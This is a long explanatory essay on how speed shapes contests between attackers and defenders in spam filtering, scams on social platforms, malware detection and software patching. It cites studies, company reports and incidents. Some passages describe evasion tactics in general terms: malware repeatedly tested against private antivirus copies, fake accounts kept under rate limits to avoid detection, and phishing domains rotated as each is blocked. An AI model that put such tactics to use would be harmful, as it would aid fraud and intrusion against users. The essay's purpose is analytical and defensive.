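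False positives kept the price of accounts from going much higher. Large websites need to let real people get past mistaken blocks, and most use a phone check. Once accounts cost enough, it becomes worthwhile for spammers to buy SIM cards in bulk and pass the check too, which limits how much attackers must spend to rebuild.

### The fight over links

Spammers needed links more than any other feature of a message, because buyers had to be able to reach the shop. They first used ordinary clickable links, but filters started to block every message that contained a known bad one. Spammers then broke up the links and asked readers to reassemble them. Many readers couldn't or wouldn't, so profits fell.

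Next, spammers bought random domains in bulk. Names ending in .com were expensive, so they turned to cheap or free endings such as .cc. The reputations of those endings collapsed, and the companies that sell domains began to crack down.

Spammers then began using other sites' good reputations. They created blogs on Blogspot and LiveJournal and hid their links behind link-shortening services. A filter that blocked all of Blogspot would have blocked much legitimate mail. Some spammers also broke into websites, but this worked less well because most websites appear too rarely in legitimate mail to have a strong reputation.

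Finally, Google and other large hosts connected their spam filters to their hosting systems, which then took pages down automatically when their reputation fell. The first versions were too slow, and one of Hearn's projects was to make takedowns real-time.

Speed was decisive mainly in this last round. In the earlier rounds, spammers struggled because each new way around the filter cost more or produced fewer sales than the one before. Breaking up links, for example, was meant to evade the filter, but it also made the spam less effective at selling.

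When spammers moved to blogs and link shorteners, they also pushed part of the problem onto other companies. Every link shortener, including those unconnected to Gmail, had to start defending its own domain.

### Faster updates at Facebook

People trust Facebook messages more than email because the messages often come from friends, and an attack can spread through its own victims. The phishing campaign that Stein and colleagues chart grew this way until the system detected it in the eighth hour. The system responded immediately, then improved its response by returning stolen accounts to their owners, so the attackers also could no longer send messages from them.

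If a campaign like this doubles every hour, only about 6 percent of the messages from its first eight hours are sent in the first four. Catching it at hour four would prevent the other 94 percent or so.

Before the redesign, responding to a new attack often meant writing new code. If an engineer noticed that phishing messages linked to unusual domains, for example, they had to write that feature into the program, get the code reviewed and tested, and install it on thousands of machines. Stein and colleagues built FXL, a small programming language in which engineers describe new features and rules. Engineers can load these, along with new models, into the running system without restarting anything.

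Two precautions made fast updates safer. Engineers could test a new model on a copy of some of the live traffic to check that it was reliable and did not slow the site down. They could also exempt a small group of users from a rule. If the rule hid friend requests classified as unwanted, for example, engineers could see whether the exempt users really rejected them.

The system collected evidence at three speeds:

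| Type of evidence | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counts | How often a link has appeared in the past hour | 10 to 15 milliseconds |
| More complex calculations | Combined records about an IP address or link | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Calculations over all activity | How many different users posted a link the previous day | Up to a day |

Facebook used fast features to shorten attacks and slower ones to make its fixes last longer. Attackers found it harder to adapt to the slower features, which used more data and more complex calculations, so a defender who considered only response time would discard a useful defense.

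Other features were costly for attackers to evade because of what they measured. In the talk *Protecting the Graph*, Stein (2011) says that domains and web addresses are cheap for phishers, and text is cheaper. The engineers therefore preferred features such as IP addresses, which pushed attackers into using botnets and proxies. But the same feature can be more useful to one defender than another. Hearn says that botnet mail was the easiest kind to filter, because home computers should not be sending email directly, and spam fighters had mapped which addresses belonged to homes. That map would be of little use on Facebook, since people normally log in from home.

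Besides hiding its responses from phishers, Facebook made up for slow detection by routing clicks on links through its own server. The server could stop or warn the user if the link had turned out to be malicious since the message arrived. Gmail similarly puts a red banner on delivered mail if it later discovers that a link leads to a phishing page. These checks give the defender extra time because a link does no harm until someone clicks it. The extra time is longer for email, which people may open only a few times a day, than for chat.

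### A rougher filter today

Stein and colleagues prefer a rough classifier today to a better one tomorrow, mainly because an attack can reach far more users in a day. They add that the attack changes in the meantime, so the data used to build the better classifier is already going out of date, and that engineers who spend the day improving one classifier are not working on other ongoing attacks.

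Their numerical example, in which an extra day halves the false-positive rate, depends on the attack growing from 1,000 users to 100,000 overnight. If it affected only 1,100 users the next day, the extra day could easily be worthwhile.

The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. Bursztein says that Gmail would rather let a spam message into the inbox than send a good message to the spam folder, because people rarely check that folder and may miss something important. For logins, Gmail would rather challenge a real user than let a phisher in, because the user only has to pass an extra security check, while the phisher can do serious damage.

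Rough filters are sometimes useful at Gmail. When attackers began hiding malicious commands in .lnk files (Windows shortcuts), Gmail used an emergency system to block every .lnk file. This was acceptable because few people need to email shortcuts.

### Fake accounts that stayed quiet

Facebook seems to have detected attacks faster when they generated more activity. In April 2011, an attack tricked some users, took over their accounts and sent their friends messages about a free iPad. Such attacks can produce millions of messages a minute. Giles reports in *Facebook releases cyber-security system details* that Facebook's system began to develop a signature for the spam within seconds, using links, keywords, IP addresses and the messages that users were reporting. By contrast, the phishing campaign that started with a few accounts lasted more than seven hours.

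*The Socialbot Network*, by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, describes an experiment the same year that tested a much quieter attack. The researchers used a program to run 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks. The accounts first sent friend requests to random users, and 19 percent accepted. They then sent requests to friends of their new friends, and 55 percent accepted. In all, 3,055 of 8,570 requests succeeded. This let the researchers read information that users showed only to friends, including thousands of email addresses.

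Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts, each because users had flagged it. Boshmaf and colleagues saw no sign that the system had detected an organized campaign. They had limited each account to 25 requests per day, which avoided CAPTCHAs.

In the researchers' pilot study, Facebook blocked 93 percent of 15 fake accounts. The researchers then had the fake accounts befriend each other first, so that they didn't look friendless, and post random quotations as status updates. The share of blocked accounts fell to 20 percent. The samples are small, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately, but rebuilding the accounts took almost no effort. Responding faster to the pilot accounts would only have made the researchers change their method sooner.

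Stein told Giles that real attackers would find it harder, because bots that befriend strangers get an unusually high number of rejections, and the system could learn to recognize this pattern. That is plausible, but users had ignored or rejected nearly two-thirds of the researchers' requests, and the system had not detected this in eight weeks. However, the researchers did not send spam or phishing links. Real criminals eventually have to make money from their accounts, which usually gives users more reason to complain.

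### Speed and rebuild cost together

Hearn writes that the faster side wins many spam fights, but in his slides he attributes the end of bulk spam from Gmail accounts to the price of those accounts. The effects of speed and price are hard to separate, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a spammer buys accounts at $25 per thousand and sends 100 messages from each before Gmail closes it. The accounts then cost the spammer 25 cents per thousand messages. If the price of accounts rises to $125 per thousand, that cost rises to $1.25. If Gmail also becomes ten times faster and closes each account after 10 messages, it rises to $12.50. The higher price multiplies the cost by five and the faster closures multiply it by ten, so together they multiply it by 50.

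If accounts were free, the spammer would respond to the same speed-up by using ten times as many, at no extra cost. Faster responses therefore helped defenders by making attackers replace expensive things more often. They helped much less where replacements cost almost nothing, as with the fake accounts in the pilot study.

Raising the price of accounts would also have achieved little if Gmail had been slow to close them, because a high price doesn't deter a spammer who can use an account for a month. The evidence can't show how much of the improvement came from higher prices and how much from faster closures, because Gmail and Facebook worked on both at the same time and neither ran a comparison.

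### Where the spammers went in 2010

Hearn says that by the middle of 2010 some spammers could no longer make money with their old methods, and they began breaking into real people's accounts with passwords stolen elsewhere and sending spam to the victims' contacts. A hijacked account already had a good reputation and contacts who trusted its owner, so a spammer could avoid both the cost of a new account and its lack of history.

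His slides date the change to April 2010. At the peak, attackers tried more than a million stolen logins each day and got into more than 100,000 accounts. This was worse for victims than the spam it replaced, because a stranger could now read their mail.

Gmail's abuse team became an anti-hijacking team. It built a system that estimated the risk of each login in less than a tenth of a second, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Google was checking 60,000 to 100,000 logins a second, so this rate would mean up to 100 false alarms a second. That is acceptable only if real users can easily prove who they are. After about two years, hijacking through Gmail's website had largely stopped, and Google declared victory in early 2013.

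Hearn wrote in 2014 that the spam war looked won from Gmail's perspective, "for now, at least". He doesn't say what the hijackers did next. Some may have given up, but others may have attacked services with weaker defenses, where Gmail's staff wouldn't have seen them. For the public, the first success in 2010 partly replaced one harm with another, and Gmail's users weren't better off until it added a second defense.

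### Scams on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 2026

Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes the same kind of movement in its regular reports on scammers. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". For example, Meta improved its detection of fake videos of celebrities promoting investments, and user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80 percent. Scammers then began to pose as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check. The drop in user reports does not measure how many people lost money.

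AI has made the easiest parts of a scam easier. Meta found scammers using it at every stage, to mass-produce profiles, fabricate pictures and adapt their messages to other languages. Text was already the easiest thing to change in 2011, so filters that depend on wording lose the most effectiveness. Meta says its defenses rely on behavior and technical signs, which don't depend on how convincing a message is. Scammers still struggle to automate the parts that involve banks, such as setting up believable businesses to receive money and laundering the proceeds.

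More convincing messages can still make a scam more profitable by fooling more of the people they reach. Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) reports that Meta saw scam groups moving from high-volume romance and cryptocurrency schemes to more targeted ones, including some aimed at wealthy people. By the profit formula, a scammer who earns more from each victim can afford to rebuild more often.

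In phishing, both sides can move quickly, and blocked pages are cheap to replace. One group in Taiwan imitated the parcel-delivery pages of well-known convenience stores and registered a slightly different domain as soon as defenders blocked one. Meta began looking for newly registered domains that resembled the stores' names and blocking them before anyone used them on its platforms, instead of waiting for each new page to appear in messages. It blocked more than 10,000 domains in all, and it shares blocked links with other companies so that scammers can't use them elsewhere.

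This defense avoids the race by acting before the attack begins. It works because the group needed domain names that resembled the real brand, which made each new domain recognizable. A phisher who can use any name would be harder to anticipate.

Scammers also prepare in advance. Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. It thinks the owners were letting the accounts age so that they would look trustworthy when used. A filter that looks for bad behavior can't detect a dormant account. Meta found these partly because a program had given them Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would use, such as one equivalent to "SSSSS KKKKK" in English. A language model could generate plausible names at very little cost, but Meta also used signals from registration that may be harder to disguise.

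Such a stockpile makes a quick block less useful, because the scammer has a replacement ready. It probably isn't very expensive, since 575,000 accounts would cost less than $90,000 at the 2012 price of phone-verified Gmail accounts.

User reports, which were central to both Gmail's and Facebook's filters, are also less reliable against some of these scams. People who give money to a fake animal rescue charity expect nothing in return, so many never find out that they were cheated. Others take a strange AI-generated picture for ordinary junk, not knowing that scammers will contact anyone who comments on it. Learning from reports faster doesn't help a filter with cases that no one reports.

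In 2025, Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This percentage covers only the ads that Meta caught. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's failure to protect users from scam ads breaks EU law. The investigation indicates that fraudulent ads have been shown billions of times in the EU, and the Commission said the evidence suggests that Meta failed to learn from earlier experience (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). Meta can still respond before a final decision.

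Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content on Facebook and Instagram in the last quarter of 2025. People post hundreds of billions of items there each quarter, so even that rate could mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. For a very brief period, a software bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

Meta increasingly works with police and other companies to deprive scammers of staff, money and internet access, which are much harder to replace than Facebook accounts. In May 2026 it joined an operation against scam centers in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked workers to run scams. Meta removed 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million, and Thai police arrested 63 people.

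Even so, Meta sees signs that pressure on the Southeast Asian centers has pushed some activity to other countries. Police in Sri Lanka arrested more than a thousand foreigners in connection with cybercrime, and Meta continued to find large networks in West Africa and South Asia. In October, Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) announced an operation by Meta, 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries, this time against networks in West Africa.

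## Malware detection

When a spammer sends test messages to a Gmail account, they pass through Google's servers, and Google can learn from them. Malware writers can often test their malware (software written to steal from or damage the computers it runs on) without the defender seeing it. Many antivirus products are free or cheap, so a malware writer can install one on a spare computer, disconnect it from the internet and test file after file against it. The antivirus company has to send its updates to every customer, including the malware writer, but it never sees the files that failed to evade detection.

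### From signatures to behavior and reputation

Early antivirus programs relied on signatures. An analyst studied a malicious file and made a signature from it, either a distinctive sequence of bytes or a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the whole file. The antivirus company sent the signature to its customers, whose computers then blocked any file that matched. Signatures are quick to check and rarely match a legitimate file, but changing a single byte changes the hash. Malware authors therefore use programs that compress or encrypt each copy differently, so every victim can receive a unique file that does the same thing. Once an author has such a program, making another version takes almost no effort.

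In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret. After the flaws became public, the number of malware variants exploiting them rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), they doubt that repackaging the same files explains the whole rise. Whatever the cause, analysts could hardly write signatures for so many files one at a time.

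Behavior monitoring tracks what a program does, such as which files it opens and which computers it contacts. The antivirus product can monitor the program on the customer's computer, or the company can run it in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. Escaping detection this way usually takes more work, because malware has to do certain things to be useful to its author. But sandboxes are expensive to run at scale, and they record only what the program does during the test. *Moirae* (2026), a detection system in which AI agents examine running Android apps, caught only about 77 percent of the malware from 2021, partly because some malicious behavior appears only under certain conditions.

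In a cloud lookup, the security product sends a file's fingerprint to the vendor's servers, which return a verdict. The vendor can change that verdict without shipping anything to customers. It can also count how many customers have the file. Automatically creating a different file for each victim can therefore make each copy look suspicious, because no other customer has it. Bilge and Dumitras expect reputation scores based on such counts to make secret attacks less effective. But a small developer's new program is also rare, so blocking every unfamiliar file would produce many false positives.

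### Testing in private

According to *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection with language models, malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus products. They revise the file until no product detects it. VirusTotal shares files with antivirus companies, so more careful developers test on private copies of the products.

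When malware authors can privately test their files against a detector, its catch rate overstates how well it protects customers. Suppose a product catches 98 percent of the variants that an author can generate. If the author tries 200 of them and their chances of evading detection are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is about 98 percent. The author then releases only that one, and customers face a file that the product will miss until its next update.

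Antivirus updates also lose their effectiveness sooner. Facebook could hide its response from a phisher for a while, but an antivirus update reaches the malware author's test computer at the same time as everyone else's. The author can test the current malware file against the update, see that the file is now detected, and start on a replacement before losing many victims.

Cloud lookups take away part of this advantage. A malware author who tests offline doesn't learn whether the company's servers would flag the file, and one who tests online may reveal the file to the company. In the malware study *Whetstones*, Zihan Luo's experimental malware went undetected by four security products running together on an isolated computer, but Luo had turned off Microsoft Defender's cloud submission. The result therefore shows that the local defenses were weak, but doesn't show what the cloud defenses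 would have caught.

### How detectors age

Many products now use classifiers trained on old malware and legitimate programs. These classifiers become less accurate as both kinds of program change, which researchers call concept drift. For years, published tests did not show this decline because researchers shuffled their whole collection before splitting it into training and test sets, so a detector could learn from malware that appeared after the files it was tested on.

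Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malware. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, scored 0.91 and 0.83 on shuffled data. When they were trained on 2014 apps and tested on apps from the following two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

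Newer and larger tests show the same decline. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of more than a million Android apps. It trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later ones. The detectors scored 0.95 to 0.97 on apps from the training years, 0.53 to 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.42 to 0.48 on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware they missed rose from 2–5 percent to 64–70 percent. The false-positive rate fell below 2 percent, so a company that judged its detector by customers' complaints about false alarms would think it was improving.

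Detectors that rely on an app's behavior also become less effective over time, even though behavior might seem harder to change than the contents of a file. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 858,859 Android apps. With features taken from the app's files, six detectors scored 0.88 to 0.92 on apps from the training period and 0.28 to 0.36 on those furthest from it in time. With features recorded in a sandbox, their scores fell from 0.77 to 0.85 on the first group to 0.25 to 0.33 on the second. The behavior features included domain names and file paths, which are easy to change, so a detector that used only behavior more essential to the malware might stay effective longer. Combining several kinds of features helped some detectors, and the best combination scored 0.48 on the most distant apps.

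Attackers cause only part of the aging these studies measure, since Android and legitimate apps change too. On the other hand, all three collections leave out the hardest cases, malware that nearly every antivirus product missed. The researchers counted an app as malware only if at least four products flagged it, and they discarded apps flagged by one to three.

Detectors that don't learn from a fixed collection of old malware may lose accuracy more slowly over time. In the *Moirae* experiment, one conventional detector fell from 92 percent accuracy on apps from 2017 to 62 percent on apps from 2021, while the AI agents stayed between about 87 and 92 percent without retraining. The comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, because a language model's training data could have included information about malware from those years.

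### What faster retraining recovers

Retraining helps, but somebody has to label the new apps first. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained both detectors every month and varied how many new apps they labeled. When they labeled only some of the apps, they chose the ones the detector was least certain about. The working days in the table are based on an estimate they quote, that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand.

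| Apps labeled over two years | Working days needed | Average F1, DREBIN | Average F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Nine days of work recover more than half of what DREBIN can gain from retraining, and labeling more than 18,000 apps adds almost nothing. Even with every app labeled, neither detector regains its score on shuffled data, because each month brings malware that wasn't in the training data.

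For these detectors, choosing the right files to label matters more than labeling all of them. Retraining also doesn't seem to need a fixed schedule. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared, across 400 experiments, detectors retrained on a fixed schedule, detectors retrained only when a statistical test showed that the incoming files had changed, and detectors that were never retrained. Retraining only when the files had changed was only slightly less accurate than retraining on a schedule, and far more accurate than never retraining.

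The delay in getting reliable labels limits how fast defenders can update their detectors. VirusTotal processes about 1.8 million files a day, according to Kamol and colleagues, so people can examine only a tiny fraction. Automatic labels from antivirus products take less work, but Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that the products' verdicts on a file take about a year to settle. A company that retrains every hour on new verdicts is therefore training partly on the products' errors.

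Retraining can even make a detector easier to fool. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested detectors hardened by training on deliberately disguised malware. Attackers who knew the detector's internals got past the hardened version only 0.1 percent of the time. After a standard update with newly labeled files, the detector recognized ordinary new malware better, but the attackers succeeded 19.4 percent of the time. Adding disguised malware to every update kept the attackers' success rate at 0.6 percent, with almost the same accuracy on new files. A defender in a hurry could easily skip this step, since the usual accuracy tests would show no loss.

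### Attacks that stayed hidden

All of these methods require somebody to notice the malware eventually. Bilge and Dumitras measured how long some attacks went unnoticed. They identified malicious files known to exploit publicly disclosed software flaws, then searched Symantec's records of past downloads to see when each file first appeared on a customer's computer. If a file appeared before the flaw was announced, attackers had been using the flaw in secret, which is known as a zero-day attack.

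The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they became public, including 11 not previously known to have been used this way. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before the flaw became public, with a median of 8 months and an average of 312 days. Fifteen of them reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. These small attacks resemble the fake Facebook accounts that drew little attention by sending few requests. But large attacks can also stay hidden for a time. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without detection.

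A faster update process barely helps against an attack that goes unnoticed for months. If an attack runs for 312 days before anyone notices it, and the company then takes a day to ship a signature, shipping in an hour instead would shorten the total time from attack to signature by about 0.3 percent. Finding the attack a month earlier would shorten it by about 10 percent.

The figures come from 2008 to 2011, when cloud lookups and behavior monitoring were less common, so they may not describe current products. Bilge and Dumitras also measured each duration only up to the date the flaw became public, and an antivirus product might have blocked some of the files before or after that date. They regard the durations as lower bounds because their records began in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier.

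### Measuring who keeps up

Response time alone can't show whether a defender is keeping up, because a quick update may do nothing against current attacks. Mireles, Ficke and colleagues (2019), in *Metrics Towards Measuring Cyber Agility*, proposed measures that take both speed and effect into account. They call each new version of an attack or a defense a generation, and they replay recorded attacks against older and newer versions of the defense. If D(t, s) is the share of attacks from day s that the defense from day t detects, the main measures for the defender are as follows:

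| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Generation time | Time from one version to the next |
| Effective generation time | Time until a version that detects today's attacks better than today's version does |
| Triggering time | Age of the past attack whose detection a new version improves the most |
| Lagging-behind time | Smallest delay k for which D(t, t − k) reaches an acceptable level |
| Relative generational impact | D(t, t) − D(t − 1, t − 1), the daily change when both sides may have moved |

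The researchers tried the measures on 18 versions of Snort, a program that looks for attacks in network traffic rather than in files. One set of attacks came from a honeypot, a group of decoy services that collected attacks at about 7,000 internet addresses between 2013 and 2015. On this data, the effective generation time was on average three times the generation time. In one case, Snort took 208 days to improve against an attack. Most versions made their biggest improvement against old attacks, and even the two most up-to-date ones were responding to attacks about two months old. Some versions did worse than earlier ones against the same attack, because Snort's developers had removed rules to reduce false positives.

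Mireles and colleagues conclude that Snort and the attackers were in a stalemate because the average gain over the whole period was only about 0.01 percent. This is weak evidence because their formula adds up half of each day's change and divides by the number of days, so most of the ups and downs cancel. Over 1,000 days, the result couldn't exceed 0.05 percent even if Snort had gone from detecting nothing to detecting everything. The average detection rate, 8 percent, is easier to interpret, although the decoys recorded only the first steps of an attack, which probably made Snort look worse than it was.

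The other set of attacks came from three yearly hacking contests at the DEFCON conference. The researchers estimated that Snort lagged the attackers by 1.14 years, counting a detection rate of 12 percent as acceptable. The exact figure means little because it rests on only three days of attacks and such a low threshold. Defenders did anticipate attackers once, when a version of Snort released about 400 days before the 2014 contest sharply improved detection of the attacks used there. The researchers suggest that Snort's developers may have seen a published demonstration of the technique before attackers adopted it.

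Neither data set captures a full response loop, because the contestants weren't trying to evade Snort in particular and most honeypot attacks were probably automated. The study provides better evidence that frequent updates aren't necessarily effective than it does about which side was winning.

### Malware and a detector over four rounds

Luo's experiment in *Whetstones*, first released in August 2026, comes closer to a full attacker-defender loop. Luo built both the malware and the detector and ran them against each other on an isolated network, where the defense killed any malware it found. The malware variants differed in a few settings, and the settings for later rounds were chosen based on which variants survived.

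In the first round, the defense used fixed rules, and none of the 12 combinations of variant and defense level triggered an alert, so the malware had nothing to adapt to. In the second, Luo switched to a detector that learned what normal activity looks like, checked the machines every 90 seconds and periodically swept them for suspicious files. None of the nine variants survived. Because a round without survivors reveals little about which changes help the malware, Luo delayed the sweep in the third round, and the longest-lived of eight variants then lasted about five times as long as the shortest-lived. In the fourth, Luo ran eight new variants three times each for 10 minutes. One survived all three runs undetected and finished its tasks, another survived two runs, and the other six survived none.

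In two rounds, the attacker went from having no surviving variants to having one that survived all three of its runs. But that result is compatible with a true survival rate as low as 37 percent, and picking the best of eight variants makes a lucky result more likely. Each run was also short and included only one sweep. Luo had planned another check that might have caught the surviving variant, but hadn't tested it.

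Another weakness is that Luo built both the malware and the detector, so the malware may be unusually easy or hard for the detector to catch. On public recordings of other people's attacks, the detector caught 63 percent of attack events on average, compared with 93 percent for Luo's malware. The results on public data also support updating the detector often. It raised no false alarms in the period it was trained on, but about a week later it wrongly flagged 23 to 24 percent of normal events. That rate fell to about 5 percent over the next two days, so the detector's age can't be the only cause.

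Luo did not test the claim in *Whetstones* that frequent small updates set attackers back. Luo did not compare a detector that changed often with one that changed rarely in any round, and none of the 11 follow-up experiments Luo has registered would do so. Luo's test against four security products on an isolated computer counts against the claim, because an attacker could repeat such a test after every update for little more than the cost of computer time.

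The argument is stronger for detectors that learn the normal activity of one network, because an attacker can't copy that network to test against in private. It could also hold for cloud lookups if each query reveals the file to the defender. A useful experiment would keep the malware and the detector the same, vary only the time between updates, and compare attackers who can test in private with attackers who can't.

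### What a bad update can cost

Fast updates carry their own risk, which became obvious on July 19, 2024. The US company CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon that runs partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch other programs closely. CrowdStrike regularly sent Falcon small files describing new attack behavior. These files reached customers much faster than full software releases did, including customers who had chosen to stay on an older version.

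One of the files that day made Falcon read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many of them crashed again whenever they started, so they couldn't reliably download the correction. Staff had to repair them one at a time, and customers needed days or longer to recover. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

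The usual protection is staged release, in which a company sends an update first to its own test machines, then to a small share of customers, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike promised to do this for its small files as well and to give customers more control over when they receive them.

Releasing an update in stages slows the response to an attack, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how fast the attack spreads. In a hypothetical example, a company protects 8.5 million computers, and one update in 10,000 crashes every machine that receives it. Sending each update to everyone at once causes an average of 850 crashes per update. If the company instead sends it to 1 percent of customers, to another 9 percent after an hour and to the rest after four hours, it can stop a bad update in the first hour, and the average falls to about 9. But customers wait an average of 3.7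 hours for the update. If the attack infects 200 unprotected computers an hour, the delay allows about 740 infections, slightly fewer than the number of crashes avoided. If it infects 2,000 an hour, the delay allows about 7,400, and the company should release the update faster unless a crash does far more damage than an infection.

Staging can also give a malware author early access to the update. An author with one copy of the product has a 1 percent chance of being in the first group, but with 100 copies the chance rises to 63 percent. An author in that group can spend up to four hours reworking the malware before most customers have the update. The company can make this harder by starting with its own staff and customers it knows.

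## Software vulnerabilities and patches

An antivirus company can usually send an update straight to its customers' computers, but the maker of a server program or network device often has to publish a fix and let each customer decide when to install it. A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner doesn't want, such as run the attacker's code. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the flaw.

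### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

The work has four steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw. Researchers who find one usually tell the vendor privately and give it time to prepare a fix.
2. The vendor, or the volunteers who maintain an open-source program, confirm the flaw, write a fix and test it.
3. They publish the fix, called a patch, usually with a short description and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalog.
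4. Each customer works out which machines need the patch, checks that it doesn't break anything, and installs it.

A software patch protects only the customers who have installed it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the program before and after the patch, find the lines that changed, and work out what input would trigger the flaw. The vendor can't hide the patch from attackers, because any customer might be one. By contrast, when Gmail blocks a new kind of spam, the block protects every user at once, and the spammer has to guess what changed.

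For a flaw that nobody attacked before the patch came out, the danger to a customer depends on two delays:

days exposed = days until the customer installs the patch − days until attackers have an exploit

If a customer takes 40 days to install a patch after its release and attackers take 20 days to develop an exploit, the customer is exposed for 20 days. Exposure rises to 30 days if only the attackers become twice as fast, but falls to 10 if both sides do. A vendor that writes patches faster changes none of these figures, although it does shorten any secret attack already under way. Once attackers have an exploit on the day the patch appears, getting faster no longer increases this exposure. It then equals installation time, which only the customer can change.

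Faster iteration favors defenders less when it increases the number of patches. A company that can test and install 150 fixes a month keeps up when its vendors publish 100. If AI tools help the vendors publish 1,000, the company falls 850 behind every month, and attackers can look up where each unpatched vulnerability is. Vendors bundle many fixes into one update, so real backlogs grow more slowly than this, but publishing fixes faster can still leave customers with more known vulnerabilities they haven't patched.

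### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. Its "time to exploit" is the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack using the flaw. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) lists −1 day for 2024 and a projected −10 for 2026. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate of −7 for 2025.

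The average is negative because it includes attacks that began before a patch existed as well as those that began afterwards, so it doesn't measure how quickly attackers work from patches. Of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied for 2023, attackers used 97 as zero-days, before a patch was available, and 41 only afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. A few attacks that began long before a patch can greatly lower the average. For example, if attackers first exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 180 days before it, the average is −9 days.

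VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, measures something different. It starts the clock when the CVE entry is published and stops it at the earliest evidence of an attack. By this measure the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The share of flaws that attackers exploited by the day of publication moved the other way. It had risen from 23.6 percent in 2024 to about 29 percent in 2025, as Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, reported, and then fell back to 23.4 percent. VulnCheck's counts give this breakdown:

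| Time from publication to first evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

The share of newly exploited flaws that were attacked within the first month barely changed. The median fell mainly because fewer of these flaws were more than a year old. But among flaws attacked within the first month, fewer were first attacked before publication and more were first attacked after it. Attackers first used 80 flaws between one and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in only half of 2026. Attacks built from published patches would be counted in this row.

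Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers see the same shift. They found that attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and that quick attacks on disclosed flaws contributed more to the increase than new zero-days did. The researchers suggest that attackers may be using language models to compare program versions, patches and advisories. One of their examples is a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent found on its own. A group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

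Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a figure from the security company Rapid7 that looks far worse than VulnCheck's. Each company tracks its own selection of flaws, and a company that includes many old flaws will report longer delays, so the trend in one company's figures over time is more informative than their level.

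How hard a flaw is to exploit also affects how soon attacks begin. Mandiant compared a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin, which attackers used soon after an exploit became available, with a memory flaw in Fortinet's network software. The Fortinet flaw also got immediate publicity and public exploits, but attacks took much longer to appear because an exploit had to get around several other protections. If AI makes difficult exploits easier to write, customers will lose a delay they have been relying on.

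### How long installation takes

Customers have been getting slower to patch. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches tracks flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been exploited by attackers. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median time to fully patch one of these flaws rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organizations had fully fixed fell from 38 percent to 26 percent. Exploited flaws became the most common way into a victim's network, accounting for 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent.

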